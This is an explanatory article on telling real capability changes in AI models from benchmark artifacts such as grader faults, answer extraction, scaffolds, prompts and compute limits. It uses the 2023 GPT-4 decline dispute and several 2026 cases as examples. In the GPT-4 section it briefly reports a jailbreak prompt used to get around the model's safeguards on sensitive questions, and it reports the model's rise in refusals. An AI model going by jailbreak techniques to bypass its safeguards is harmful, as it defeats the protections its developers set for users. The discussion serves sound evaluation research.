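# Checking whether a change in an AI model's test scores is a change in its ability

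## What a test score measures and how it can change when the model does not

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or errands for a simulated customer. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that the model got right. Benchmark scores have influenced the direction of AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the "deep learning revolution" to 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. Most new benchmarks now test large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text in reply to a prompt.

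When a score rises or falls sharply between two versions of a model, the model has often become better or worse. But a score comes from a series of steps, and the model carries out only one of them. A change in any other step can change the score even if the model stays the same.

### One question on its way to a score

Evaluators can run different sets of tasks from the same benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, because of infrastructure trouble. If the missing tasks are harder or easier than the rest, or if some tasks have no fair solution, the average score depends on which tasks are run.

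Next the evaluator puts the question in a prompt. Epoch AI compared four public programs that run GPQA-Diamond and found four different wordings. One ends with an instruction to think step by step, and another requires a last line with "Answer:" and a letter. A wording that leads the model to skip its reasoning or reply in an unexpected format lowers the score without changing what the model knows. On this test, the effect seems small for recent models. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature (how randomly the model chooses each word) for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so that spread could be due to chance.

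A score also depends on the model's settings and the company that hosts the model. If a setting is wrong or the host is faulty, the score is that of a weaker configuration than the one reported. In one of Epoch AI's tests, a host never received the instruction for how hard gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels of effort. On tasks with many steps, the score also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and work through those steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an "agent" always measures scaffold and model together. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds alone changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

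The model's output goes to the harness, the software that runs the test, records outputs and computes scores. The harness keeps a full record of each attempt, called a transcript, which includes the outputs and tool calls. If a reply breaks off before the answer, or the connection fails and the harness records the error as a wrong answer, the failure counts against the model. Epoch AI had both problems when it ran open models through outside hosts.

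Scoring a long reply to a multiple-choice question requires finding the letter the model chose. If this step, called answer extraction, misses the answer, a correct reply scores zero. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) had five small models reason in writing about multiple-choice science questions, then read only the first character of each reply. The replies tended to open with words such as "The" or "Let", so mean accuracy was 0.142, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing. When a program searched the same replies for phrases like "the correct answer is", mean accuracy was 0.755.

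A grader, which can be a rule, program, model or person, then marks each output right or wrong, usually against an answer key. A false fail (correct work marked wrong) lowers the score, and a false pass (work marked correct that does not show the ability) raises it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the key read "96.124991…". A researcher found this and other faults. After Anthropic fixed them and switched to a less constrained scaffold, the model scored 95%. The fixes and the new scaffold came together, so it is unclear from these scores how much of the rise was due to the grader.

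Last, the harness averages the marks, and the average can be wrong if some attempts were never graded. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a public leaderboard for airline customer service on which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The harness had graded only 51% of the general-purpose agent's attempts and stored the others as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded attempts under the benchmark's own rule, the gap closed.

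The score also depends on how repeated attempts are combined. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task. Its chance of at least one success in three tries is about 98%, and its chance of succeeding all three times is about 42%. All three figures are legitimate, but an unannounced switch from one to another would look like a large gain or loss in ability.

These score differences are evaluation artifacts, which means they come from the test or its setup and not from a difference in capability.

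### Capability and behaviour

A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, whether or not a given prompt brings it out. Behaviour is what the model does in response to a particular prompt and setup. A transcript records behaviour, and people infer capability from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) made this distinction in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, during a dispute over whether OpenAI's GPT-4 had declined. They explain that a chatbot gets its capabilities from pre-training, in which the model learns to continue enormous amounts of text. This takes months for the largest models. Developers then regularly fine-tune the model, which is cheaper training that shapes how it replies. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability or suppress it, so a prompt that worked in March may fail in June even though the model still has the ability and would show it with a different prompt.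 Elicitation is an evaluator's use of prompts, tools, attempts and a computing budget to bring out a capability.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, built a case in which they could check whether a model still has an ability after its score falls. They trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps.

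To see whether the facts were gone, the researchers briefly retrained the damaged model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and even a model from the very end of the new training recovered to 96%. The retraining had not included the test questions, so the model must have held those facts all along. Retraining goes beyond elicitation in the usual sense, and someone typing questions into the damaged model would have found it close to useless. The experiment shows that a model can retain knowledge after its performance drops, but not that a better prompt will always recover that knowledge.

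Not all forgetting is harmless in this way. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that recall of old facts collapsed, partly returned while the model trained only on new facts, and then slowly and permanently declined. They traced the collapse to a shift that moved the model's internal representations of the old facts in the same direction, which disrupted recall but kept the facts distinct from one another. The later decline came from small changes to individual facts, which accumulated and gradually degraded them. Low accuracy at a single point in training could result from either process.

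A model can also succeed at a task without having the capability being tested. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and they spend much of the paper on what trying could mean for a machine. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He might fail in a badly lit room even if he has the ability, and he might pass without it if he has memorised these particular vases or if the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. Similarly, if a language model is told to answer 57 to whatever comes next and is then asked for 23 + 34, its correct reply is no evidence that it can add.

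*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) observes that people who study language models are wary of concluding that a model has an ability when it succeeds on a test, but much less wary of concluding that it lacks the ability when it fails.

Under the definition of capability, it is very hard to establish that a model cannot do something, since someone may always find a better prompt. Evaluators can address this by including the test conditions in the claim. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about what a model can do is really about a testing configuration if it doesn't include how the evaluator elicited the behavior.

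### Real, apparent and hidden changes

A comparison of two scores can therefore have several outcomes, because the capability and the score can each rise, fall or stay the same.

| | Score rises | Score falls | Score barely moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability grew | Real gain | Hidden gain | Hidden gain |
| Capability shrank | Hidden loss | Real loss | Hidden loss |
| Capability unchanged | Apparent gain | Apparent loss | No change |

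Most arguments about scores are over whether a change in score reflects a change in the model's ability. The four possible outcomes in these cases are real gain, real loss, apparent gain and apparent loss. Hidden changes, in which the ability changes but the score does not, get less attention, probably because people have no reason to investigate a score that stays the same.

A little arithmetic shows how the same flawed grader can both invent a change and hide one. Let p be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, f the share of its correct solutions that the grader fails, and g the share of its bad solutions that the grader passes. The score is

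S = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g = g + p(1 − f − g).

Say f is 0.3 and g is 0.1, and a new model raises p from 0.5 to 0.7. The score goes from 0.40 to 0.52, so a real gain of 20 points shows up as 12. Now keep the model fixed at p = 0.7 and repair the grader between two runs. The score climbs from 0.52 to 0.70, and an apparent gain of 18 points has come from nowhere. A constant fault shrinks real differences, while a fault that appears or disappears between runs creates false ones. (In practice f and g also depend on the model. A new version may format its answers differently, and then a grader that nobody has touched can produce an apparent loss.)

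A tight computing budget also hides gains. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to ten million tokens (word fragments) per attempt at problems from FrontierMath, an expert-level mathematics benchmark. The usual limit is one million. The extra tokens added 11.7 points on average, though the test used only 12 problems and the results varied widely. The two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while the later ones generally kept improving, so an evaluator who limited every model to one million tokens would have missed part of the progress between generations.

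Easy tests have a similar effect. According to Anthropic, the code-review software company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests allowed only one try at short coding problems, and the model had improved on longer ones.

A single result can also combine measurement effects with a real change. AI agents appeared to be making a growing share of their gains on harder tasks. *CurveShift* (2026) found that measurement effects, such as scores reaching their ceiling on the easier tasks, reproduced most of this shift, but a smaller real effect remained.

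### What depends on the answer, and which checks come first

Developers use capability scores to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro were broken. It warned that flawed evaluations can give "a false understanding of capabilities, misrepresenting safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy.

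Some of these errors are more harmful than others. If a model's hacking skill only appears to have risen, its developer might hold back a harmless model for some weeks. If the skill only appears to have fallen, or a real gain goes unnoticed, the developer might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. OpenAI's framework leans towards caution here, treating any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

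Nobody can examine every stage behind every claim, so it makes sense to start with the quick checks that most often overturn one. Confirming that both scores come from the same questions and the same system takes almost no effort. Rereading stored outputs for answers that the extraction step missed takes little more, as does calculating the score a model would get by always giving the same reply. Liu found the fault behind the false 13-point gap from published files, without running an agent or calling a model. We know less about how common each fault is than about how easy it is to find. Liu expects that there are many more, but bases this on how people build evaluation software, not on a survey.

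Varying the prompt comes next, because it needs new runs. The step after that is to read the work that the grader rejected and the work that it accepted, which takes expert time. OpenAI had five engineers review each suspect task. Tests of statistical significance take little effort but still belong after these steps, because a difference caused by wrongly marked answers can be statistically significant. A difference that remains after these checks deserves a serious attempt to confirm it as a change in the model, which is the expensive step. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, spent about $1,000 on one realistic trial, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store.

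## A worked case: the 2023 claim that GPT-4 had got worse

In the summer of 2023, ChatGPT users complained for weeks that GPT-4, its strongest model, was getting worse. On 13 July Peter Welinder of OpenAI wrote on Twitter, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber" (reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI*). He hypothesized that people notice more faults in a model when they use it more heavily.

Five days later a paper seemed to prove him wrong. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared two fixed versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered to programmers, from March and June 2023. They asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The older GPT-3.5 improved by nearly 80 percentage points. In a programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers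 that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%.

Fortune (2023) reported "wild fluctuations", and by the end of the month the German broadcaster DW had run *Is ChatGPT getting dumber?* (2023). Zou was more careful in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, where he called it "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was improving or declining.

### Five hundred questions with the same answer

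All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. A program that always printed "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always printed "no" would have scored 0%.

The primes came from an earlier study. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) examined cases where models make false claims in support of a wrong answer. A model that answers that a prime is not prime will usually offer a factorisation, which anyone can check. GPT-4, for example, gave 9677 as 13 × 745, but when the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor, it answered that it is not. Using only primes suited that study because it produced many false factorisations to examine, but it was a serious flaw when Chen and colleagues used the same questions to measure mathematical skill over time.

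Narayanan and Kapoor spotted the flaw and, for their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 500 composite numbers (numbers with factors other than 1 and themselves). GPT-4's March version called almost all of them prime, and its June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. On this evidence, all four versions were "equally awful" at the task, and the apparent collapse was a change in which answer GPT-4 guessed.

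In the final version of their paper, from October 2023, Chen and colleagues kept the 500 primes and added 500 composites drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-3.5's score rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

In June, the model called 98.7% of the numbers composite. It was right on 499 of the 500 composites but only 12 of the 500 primes, or 2.4%, the same figure as in the first version of the paper. If the March version also matched its earlier score on primes, its total of 84.0% means that it recognised about 70% of the composites. On that assumption, GPT-4 lost 95 points on primes between March and June but gained nearly 30 on composites. The first test measured only the loss because it contained no composites.

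Price (2024), in *Journal Article*, reprints the abstract of the 2024 journal version, which gives the corrected scores of 84% and 51%. But the old scores are still in circulation. An undated online study guide, also called *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, lists the fall from 97.6% to 2.4% among the paper's key points.

### Why the two sides still disagree

A fall from 84% to 51% on 1,000 questions is still large, and it seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version was no better than the June one. The choice of composite numbers explains most of the apparent contradiction.

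Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded every number with a factor under 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Random sampling mostly picks composites that have a small factor. Of the 16,907 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, 16,001 (94.6%) have a factor under 30, and 11,401 (67%) are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor's composites therefore came from the hardest 5% of the pool that Chen and colleagues sampled.

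Simple strategies would earn very different scores on the three sets of numbers:

| Strategy | 500 primes only | Primes and random composites | Primes and composites with no factor under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "prime" | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answer "composite" | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Answer "composite" only if the number is even or ends in 5 | 100% | 84% | 50% |
| Answer "composite" only if a prime under 30 divides the number | 100% | 97% | 50% |

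The last-digit rule would score about 84% on the revised test, which is what GPT-4 scored in March. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 followed the rule, and it probably didn't follow it exactly, since it missed a few primes and must have correctly rejected some composites that the rule would label prime. But several March transcripts are consistent with GPT-4 using something like the rule. For 16450, it wrote that the number is even and stopped there. For 9175, it found the factor 5. For 4323, it went through 17 possible divisors and wrote that each left a remainder, including 3, although 3 × 1441 = 4323.

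Both findings can be true. The March version could often spot a composite with an obvious factor and called most other numbers prime. Chen and colleagues had mostly sampled numbers on which it did better than guessing, and Narayanan and Kapoor had removed those numbers.

The two sides also interpreted the model's working differently. Asked whether 19997 is prime, the March version listed every prime up to 139 and said that none of them divides it, without showing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor took this as a sign that the model was pretending to calculate. Chen and colleagues responded by checking the March version's reasoning on eight randomly chosen numbers. They judged the logic mostly sound and the conclusion right in seven cases. When they asked about 19997 again, the model wrote out the result of each division to a decimal place or two. This comes close to what Narayanan and Kapoor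 had said would be clear evidence of reasoning, a written remainder for every divisor. The transcript for 4323 looks more like pretence, and eight cases are too few to show which kind of response was typical.

### The June version stopped showing its work

Nobody disputes that GPT-4 largely stopped writing out its reasoning on this test between March and June. The prompt told the model to think step by step, which is the usual way to get a chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out before its answer). The March version wrote one, and its replies averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged 3.9, roughly the length of "[No]". Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same thing when they ran the test.

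To measure how much this mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the questions without asking for reasoning. GPT-4's March score dropped from 84.0% to 59.6%, while its June score stayed at about 51%. The March version led by 33 points when the prompt asked for reasoning, which only that version gave, and by roughly 9 when it didn't, so most of the gap depended on the written reasoning.

The earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how strongly this one habit affects answers about primes. Their paper appeared in May 2023, before the June version of GPT-4 existed, and used the same 500 primes. GPT-4 got 374 wrong when they asked it directly, but only 37 when they added "Let's think step by step". They argue that a model which opens with "yes" or "no" has to work out the answer in a single step of computation, which isn't enough for a problem that needs many divisions one after another.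 The model then tends to produce reasoning that supports the answer it has already given.

This also suggests why GPT-4's usual answer flipped from yes to no. GPT-4 already tended to answer "no" when it replied at once, and by June it was replying at once even when told not to. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that OpenAI might have fine-tuned the model on fewer primes after March, which is possible but a less simple explanation.

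The results of a second mathematical task in the revised paper are harder to dismiss as guesswork. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers lie in a given short interval, and scored only the exact count as correct.

| GPT-4 | Without a request for reasoning | With a request for reasoning |
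|---|---|---|
| March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June | 32.0% | 35.2% |

When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the June version did slightly better than the March version. When it did, the March version wrote replies averaging over 2,000 characters and got most of the counts right, while the June version's replies averaged 10 characters. The June version mostly answered that there was one happy number and scored only 35.2%, so a fixed guess is unlikely to explain the March version's 83.6%. The March version's written steps seem to have helped it on this task, whatever it was doing with primes.

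These results explain the lower scores but don't show what the June version could no longer do. Showing that would take a prompt that made it write out its steps, and then a comparison of the two versions when both did so. If the June version still failed, the case for a lost capability would be much stronger.

### Working code that the judge rejected

The programming test had a different fault. Chen and colleagues used the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, because the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. The prompt asked for "the code only". The researchers submitted each reply unedited to LeetCode's automatic judge, which accepts a program if it is valid Python and passes the problem's tests.

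By June, GPT-4 had begun to put a line of three backquotes before and after its code. These lines are commonly used to make a chat window display code properly, but they aren't valid Python, so the judge rejected the whole reply even when the program inside was correct.

Readers noticed the problem within days. By 23 July, dblalock (2023) had updated a newsletter to say that cleaning up the replies might be enough to reverse GPT-4's decline. According to a post in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the judge accepted 26 of the 50 March programs and 5 of the June ones, but accepted 35 of the June programs after the extra text was removed. Durner, in *ChatGPT Getting Dumber*, credits the correction to Simon Boehm.

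The revised paper includes this comparison for both models:

| | Replies as written | After removing the non-code text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

GPT-4's loss of 42 points became a gain of 18. Extracting the program from the reply before grading would have avoided the false loss. The gain amounts to only nine more problems out of 50, so it could be partly luck. GPT-3.5's fall of 20 points became a rise of 2, which is a single problem.

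The prompt had asked for code and nothing else. The March version of GPT-4 complied and the June version did not, so software that ran GPT-4's replies directly would have failed on most of these problems in June. The 10% is a correct measure of how often the June replies worked when run directly, but it was badly wrong as a measure of how well GPT-4 could program.

### An agent that seemed to improve

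The same kind of fault also produced an apparent gain. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 inside an agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one source. The agent came from LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models. Its share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% with the March version of GPT-4 to 37.8% with the June version.

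The agent could only read replies in a set format, with a named action followed by text. The March version of GPT-4 often did not follow it. In one case, the model was asked whether two people were Democrats or Republicans and correctly worked out that both were Democrats. LangChain could not parse the reply and returned an error message, so the answer counted as wrong.

The March version's score of 1.2% is therefore weak evidence of whether it could answer such questions. Chen and colleagues give the format problem as one explanation for the rise, but they don't say how many of the 36.6 points it accounts for. Some of the gain may be a real improvement in ability. To find out, someone would have to reread the March replies and count the correct answers that the software discarded.

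This result also complicates the broader explanation that the researchers came to favour. *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts Over Time*, a shorter workshop version of the study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, describes a decline in GPT-4's ability to follow instructions as a common factor behind many of the changes. That explanation fits the missing reasoning and the unwanted backquotes. But in the LangChain agent it was the March version that ignored the required format, so GPT-4 had apparently become better at following some instructions even as it became worse at following others.

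### Which claims survive

GPT-4's behaviour changed a lot between March and June 2023. It no longer wrote out its reasoning when told to, it formatted code differently, and it declined many more questions. On a survey of political and social opinions, it answered 97.6% of the questions in March and 22.1% in June. Its rate of direct answers to 100 sensitive questions fell from 21% to 5%. When the researchers wrapped those questions in a well-known jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards), the rate fell from 78% to 31%. Declining to give an opinion on America's future is not a loss of skill, and OpenAI probably wanted most of these refusals.

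The evidence doesn't show a general loss of ability. On the prime test, the June version had a different default answer and left out its reasoning, and the apparent decline in programming came from the scoring. On two more conventional tests, the changes were small. GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and its score on a set of visual puzzles rose by about 2 points to 27.4%. The medical result could reflect a small real loss, although the June version also gave shorter answers on that test and skipped its reasoning in the paper's one printed example. While medical accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, 12.2% of the answers changed between versions, as the update corrected some mistakes and introduced others.

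The evidence does not rule out a loss either. Narayanan and Kapoor expected capabilities to stay largely the same, because developers do not repeat pre-training when they update a chatbot. This is plausible as a general rule, but further training can damage what a model knows, as Palit, Draye and colleagues later found in their experiments on recall. In a blog post two days after the paper appeared, OpenAI said that it aimed to make new models "smarter across the board" (quoted in CIO Dive), but conceded that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

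Some people suspected that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 on purpose to save money. The paper contains no evidence of that, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting it.

The claim that held up best was the practical one Zou made to VentureBeat, that an unexpected change in a model "can break the pipeline" of a company that has built software on it. The code test is a good example. OpenAI's fixed versions gave developers some protection, but the company kept each one for only a few months. Willison (2023), a software developer who doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all, thought the lack of release notes might be the biggest story. He asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

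## Confirm that the same questions were put to the same system

The 2023 study of GPT-4 had faults, but it put identical questions to two versions of the model that OpenAI had labelled and kept unchanged. Many claims about progress or decline rest on weaker comparisons, in which the two scores may come from different tasks, from one model under two configurations, or even from two models that share a name.

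The first check is to compare the two runs' question sets, benchmark versions, the models that actually replied, their reasoning settings, the scaffolds, and the limits on tokens and time. Any difference could explain the change in score. If the testers didn't publish these details, the scores can't yet support a claim about the model.

### Six tasks against thirty

In April 2026 BridgeMind, the team behind the coding benchmark BridgeBench, announced on X that Claude Opus 4.6 was "nerfed" (weakened). Within a week, the model's accuracy on BridgeBench's test for hallucinations (made-up false statements) had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its rank from second to tenth. The post set off a debate over whether AI companies quietly downgrade paid models to cut costs.

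*Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports computer scientist Paul Calcraft's objection that the first run had 6 tasks and the second had 30. On the 6 tasks in both runs, Opus 4.6 scored 87.6% the first time and 85.4% the second. A single made-up claim accounted for most of that 2.2-point drop, and BridgeMind had not repeated the runs, so chance could easily explain it.

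The same figures show how hard the added tasks were. If every task counts equally, 30 tasks at 68.3% add up to 2,049 points, and the 6 shared tasks at 85.4% supply 512 of them. The other 24 must have averaged about 64%. Opus 4.6 did about as well as before on the old tasks and much worse on tasks that it had not faced the first time. (Okoth doesn't explain why Calcraft's score for the first run is 87.6% when BridgeMind had announced 83.3%. They may have averaged the tasks differently, in which case 64% is only a rough figure.)

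The model may still have changed. Six tasks are too few to reveal a modest loss, and nobody has an earlier score for the other 24. Users may also have had good reason to complain. Okoth notes that after the February launch, Anthropic let Opus 4.6 adjust how much it reasons and later set its default effort to medium. Developers have also confirmed faults in served models at other times. But a 15-point drop between two different sets of tasks isn't evidence that the model changed.

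### One benchmark name, several tests

When two runs include almost the same tasks, a reader can work out the most that the difference could change the score. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* points out that leaving out the 16 could raise a model's score by at most 3.2 points, if the model solved all 484 and would have failed all 16. The likely effect is far smaller. On the benchmark developers' leaderboard, leaving out those tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

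A new version of a benchmark can change scores much more. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, such as building software from source code. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, repaired them and released version 2.1. They then ran 19 agents on both versions. Individual agents' scores changed by up to 12 points, and their leaderboard positions changed by up to three places.

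Adding a constant to old scores won't convert them into new ones, because the shift differed too much between agents. The score of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose over 7 points more than the general trend predicted, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and weak agents rarely solve hard tasks in any version. The safe course is to run both models on the same version.

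Even that may not be enough if the runs are months apart. Twelve of the 28 faulty tasks no longer worked as intended because something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since its release. Nobody had edited these tasks, but an agent that attempted them after the change faced a different problem from one that attempted them before it.

### Which model answered

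The label on a result can also be wrong. Because of a bug in its code, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and recorded the results as high effort, according to aigazine, a site that covers AI. Anyone who compared the two settings was therefore comparing two sets of medium-effort results. After Epoch AI fixed the bug, high effort did slightly better, but both settings still scored about 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines dozens of tests and puts the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

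This mistake hardly mattered, but a similar one could have. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent tester, found that GPT-5 used 23 times as many tokens at high effort as at minimal effort, and that at minimal effort it performed close to the level of the earlier GPT-4.1. If someone had recorded a minimal run as a high one, GPT-5 would have seemed almost no better than GPT-4.1. Comparing token counts is an easy way to catch such errors, since a "high" run that uses no more tokens than a medium one is worth checking. With agents, the evaluator may not control the setting. Epoch AI notes that some tools that run models on Terminal-Bench fix or adjust the reasoning effort themselves.

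In June 2026, professional testers had trouble telling which model had answered them. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, programs that screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps, and the only sign of the switch was an entry in a separate log. Testers who used Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal instead, and could then retry the prompt on Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure.

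Vals AI, a company that tests models, published scores under both rules. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The 37.6-point difference comes entirely from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, about 75 of the test's 198. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, because the higher one includes many correct answers from Opus 4.8 and the lower one counts questions blocked by the safeguards as wrong answers. On Vals AI's overall index, the scores under the two rules differed by only 0.22 points, presumably because few of the tasks involved the flagged subjects.

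Another option is to count only the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, did this after the safeguards intervened on about 35% of them. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the remaining tasks, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well ahead of Opus 4.8's 15.8%. This method measures only Fable 5, but it also changes the question set, so the comparison is fair only if the other models are scored on the same remaining tasks, as they were here. It also leaves out much of the biology and cybersecurity, which are among the subjects where scores matter most for safety decisions. Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so each of these results should be reported with its date.

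Scores can also depend on how the prompt reaches the model. Epoch AI cites the Chinese developer MiniMax, which reports a 23-point gap on a customer-service benchmark between its own programming interface and the standard one that most testing software uses. Epoch AI also found that outside hosts ran a newly released model noticeably worse than an established one, which would make the new model look weaker than it is in a comparison of old and new models.

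### What the scaffold contributes

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5's score on it rose from 42% to 95% through a new scaffold and corrected grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's own team, reports the score with the new scaffold before the grading was corrected. The exact percentages below come from the benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, and the task counts are calculated from them.

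| Claude Opus 4.5 | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent scaffold, automatic grading | 42.2% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code scaffold, automatic grading | 77.8% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code scaffold, after manual regrading | 95.5% | 42 of 44 |

The switch from CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold, to Claude Code added 35.6 points. Regrading added another 17.7, after the team marked eight tasks correct by hand and removed one that depended on a dead web link. (Adding eight passes to 35 would make 43, so one of those nine tasks had presumably counted as a pass already.)

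This split depends on the order of the two changes, because the leaderboard gives a regraded score only for the Claude Code run. If the corrected grading had also changed all eight tasks from fail to pass for CORE-Agent, its score would have been about 61% and the scaffold's contribution 34 points. If it had changed none of them, the contribution would have been 52 points. In either case, the scaffold contributed more than the grading. Extra spending doesn't explain the gain, since the Claude Code run cost $87 and the CORE-Agent runs cost more than $150 each.

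The team expected a standard scaffold to make models comparable. Its results for four Claude models show why that can fail:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |

With the scaffold held constant, Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but nearly 36 points higher in Claude Code, so someone who tested with only one scaffold could have concluded that Opus had got worse or that it had greatly improved. Each score is from a single run, and the 9-point drop is only four tasks. The team isn't sure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones.

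Running two models in the same scaffold is still useful for comparing them under one fixed setup. To find out what each model can do, an evaluator has to try scaffolds that suit it. Epoch AI similarly recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the frontier.

Epoch AI's rerun of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, shows that a better setup can raise scores even when the models stay the same. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits and retested key models, whose scores rose significantly. It gave its benchmark a new version number and by default charts only results from the new version onwards, so that nobody mistakes the jump for progress. Because Epoch AI made all three upgrades at once, the rerun can't show how much each contributed.

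Scores from different evaluators are still hard to compare. According to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*, a blog post on the upgrade, GPT-5.1 scored 68% on Epoch AI's scaffold and its successor GPT-5.2 scored 74%, while OpenAI had reported 76.3% for GPT-5.1. The newer model gained six points on Epoch AI's figures, but comparing its 74% with OpenAI's 76.3% for the older model would suggest a drop of 2.3 points.

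### Time limits and hardware

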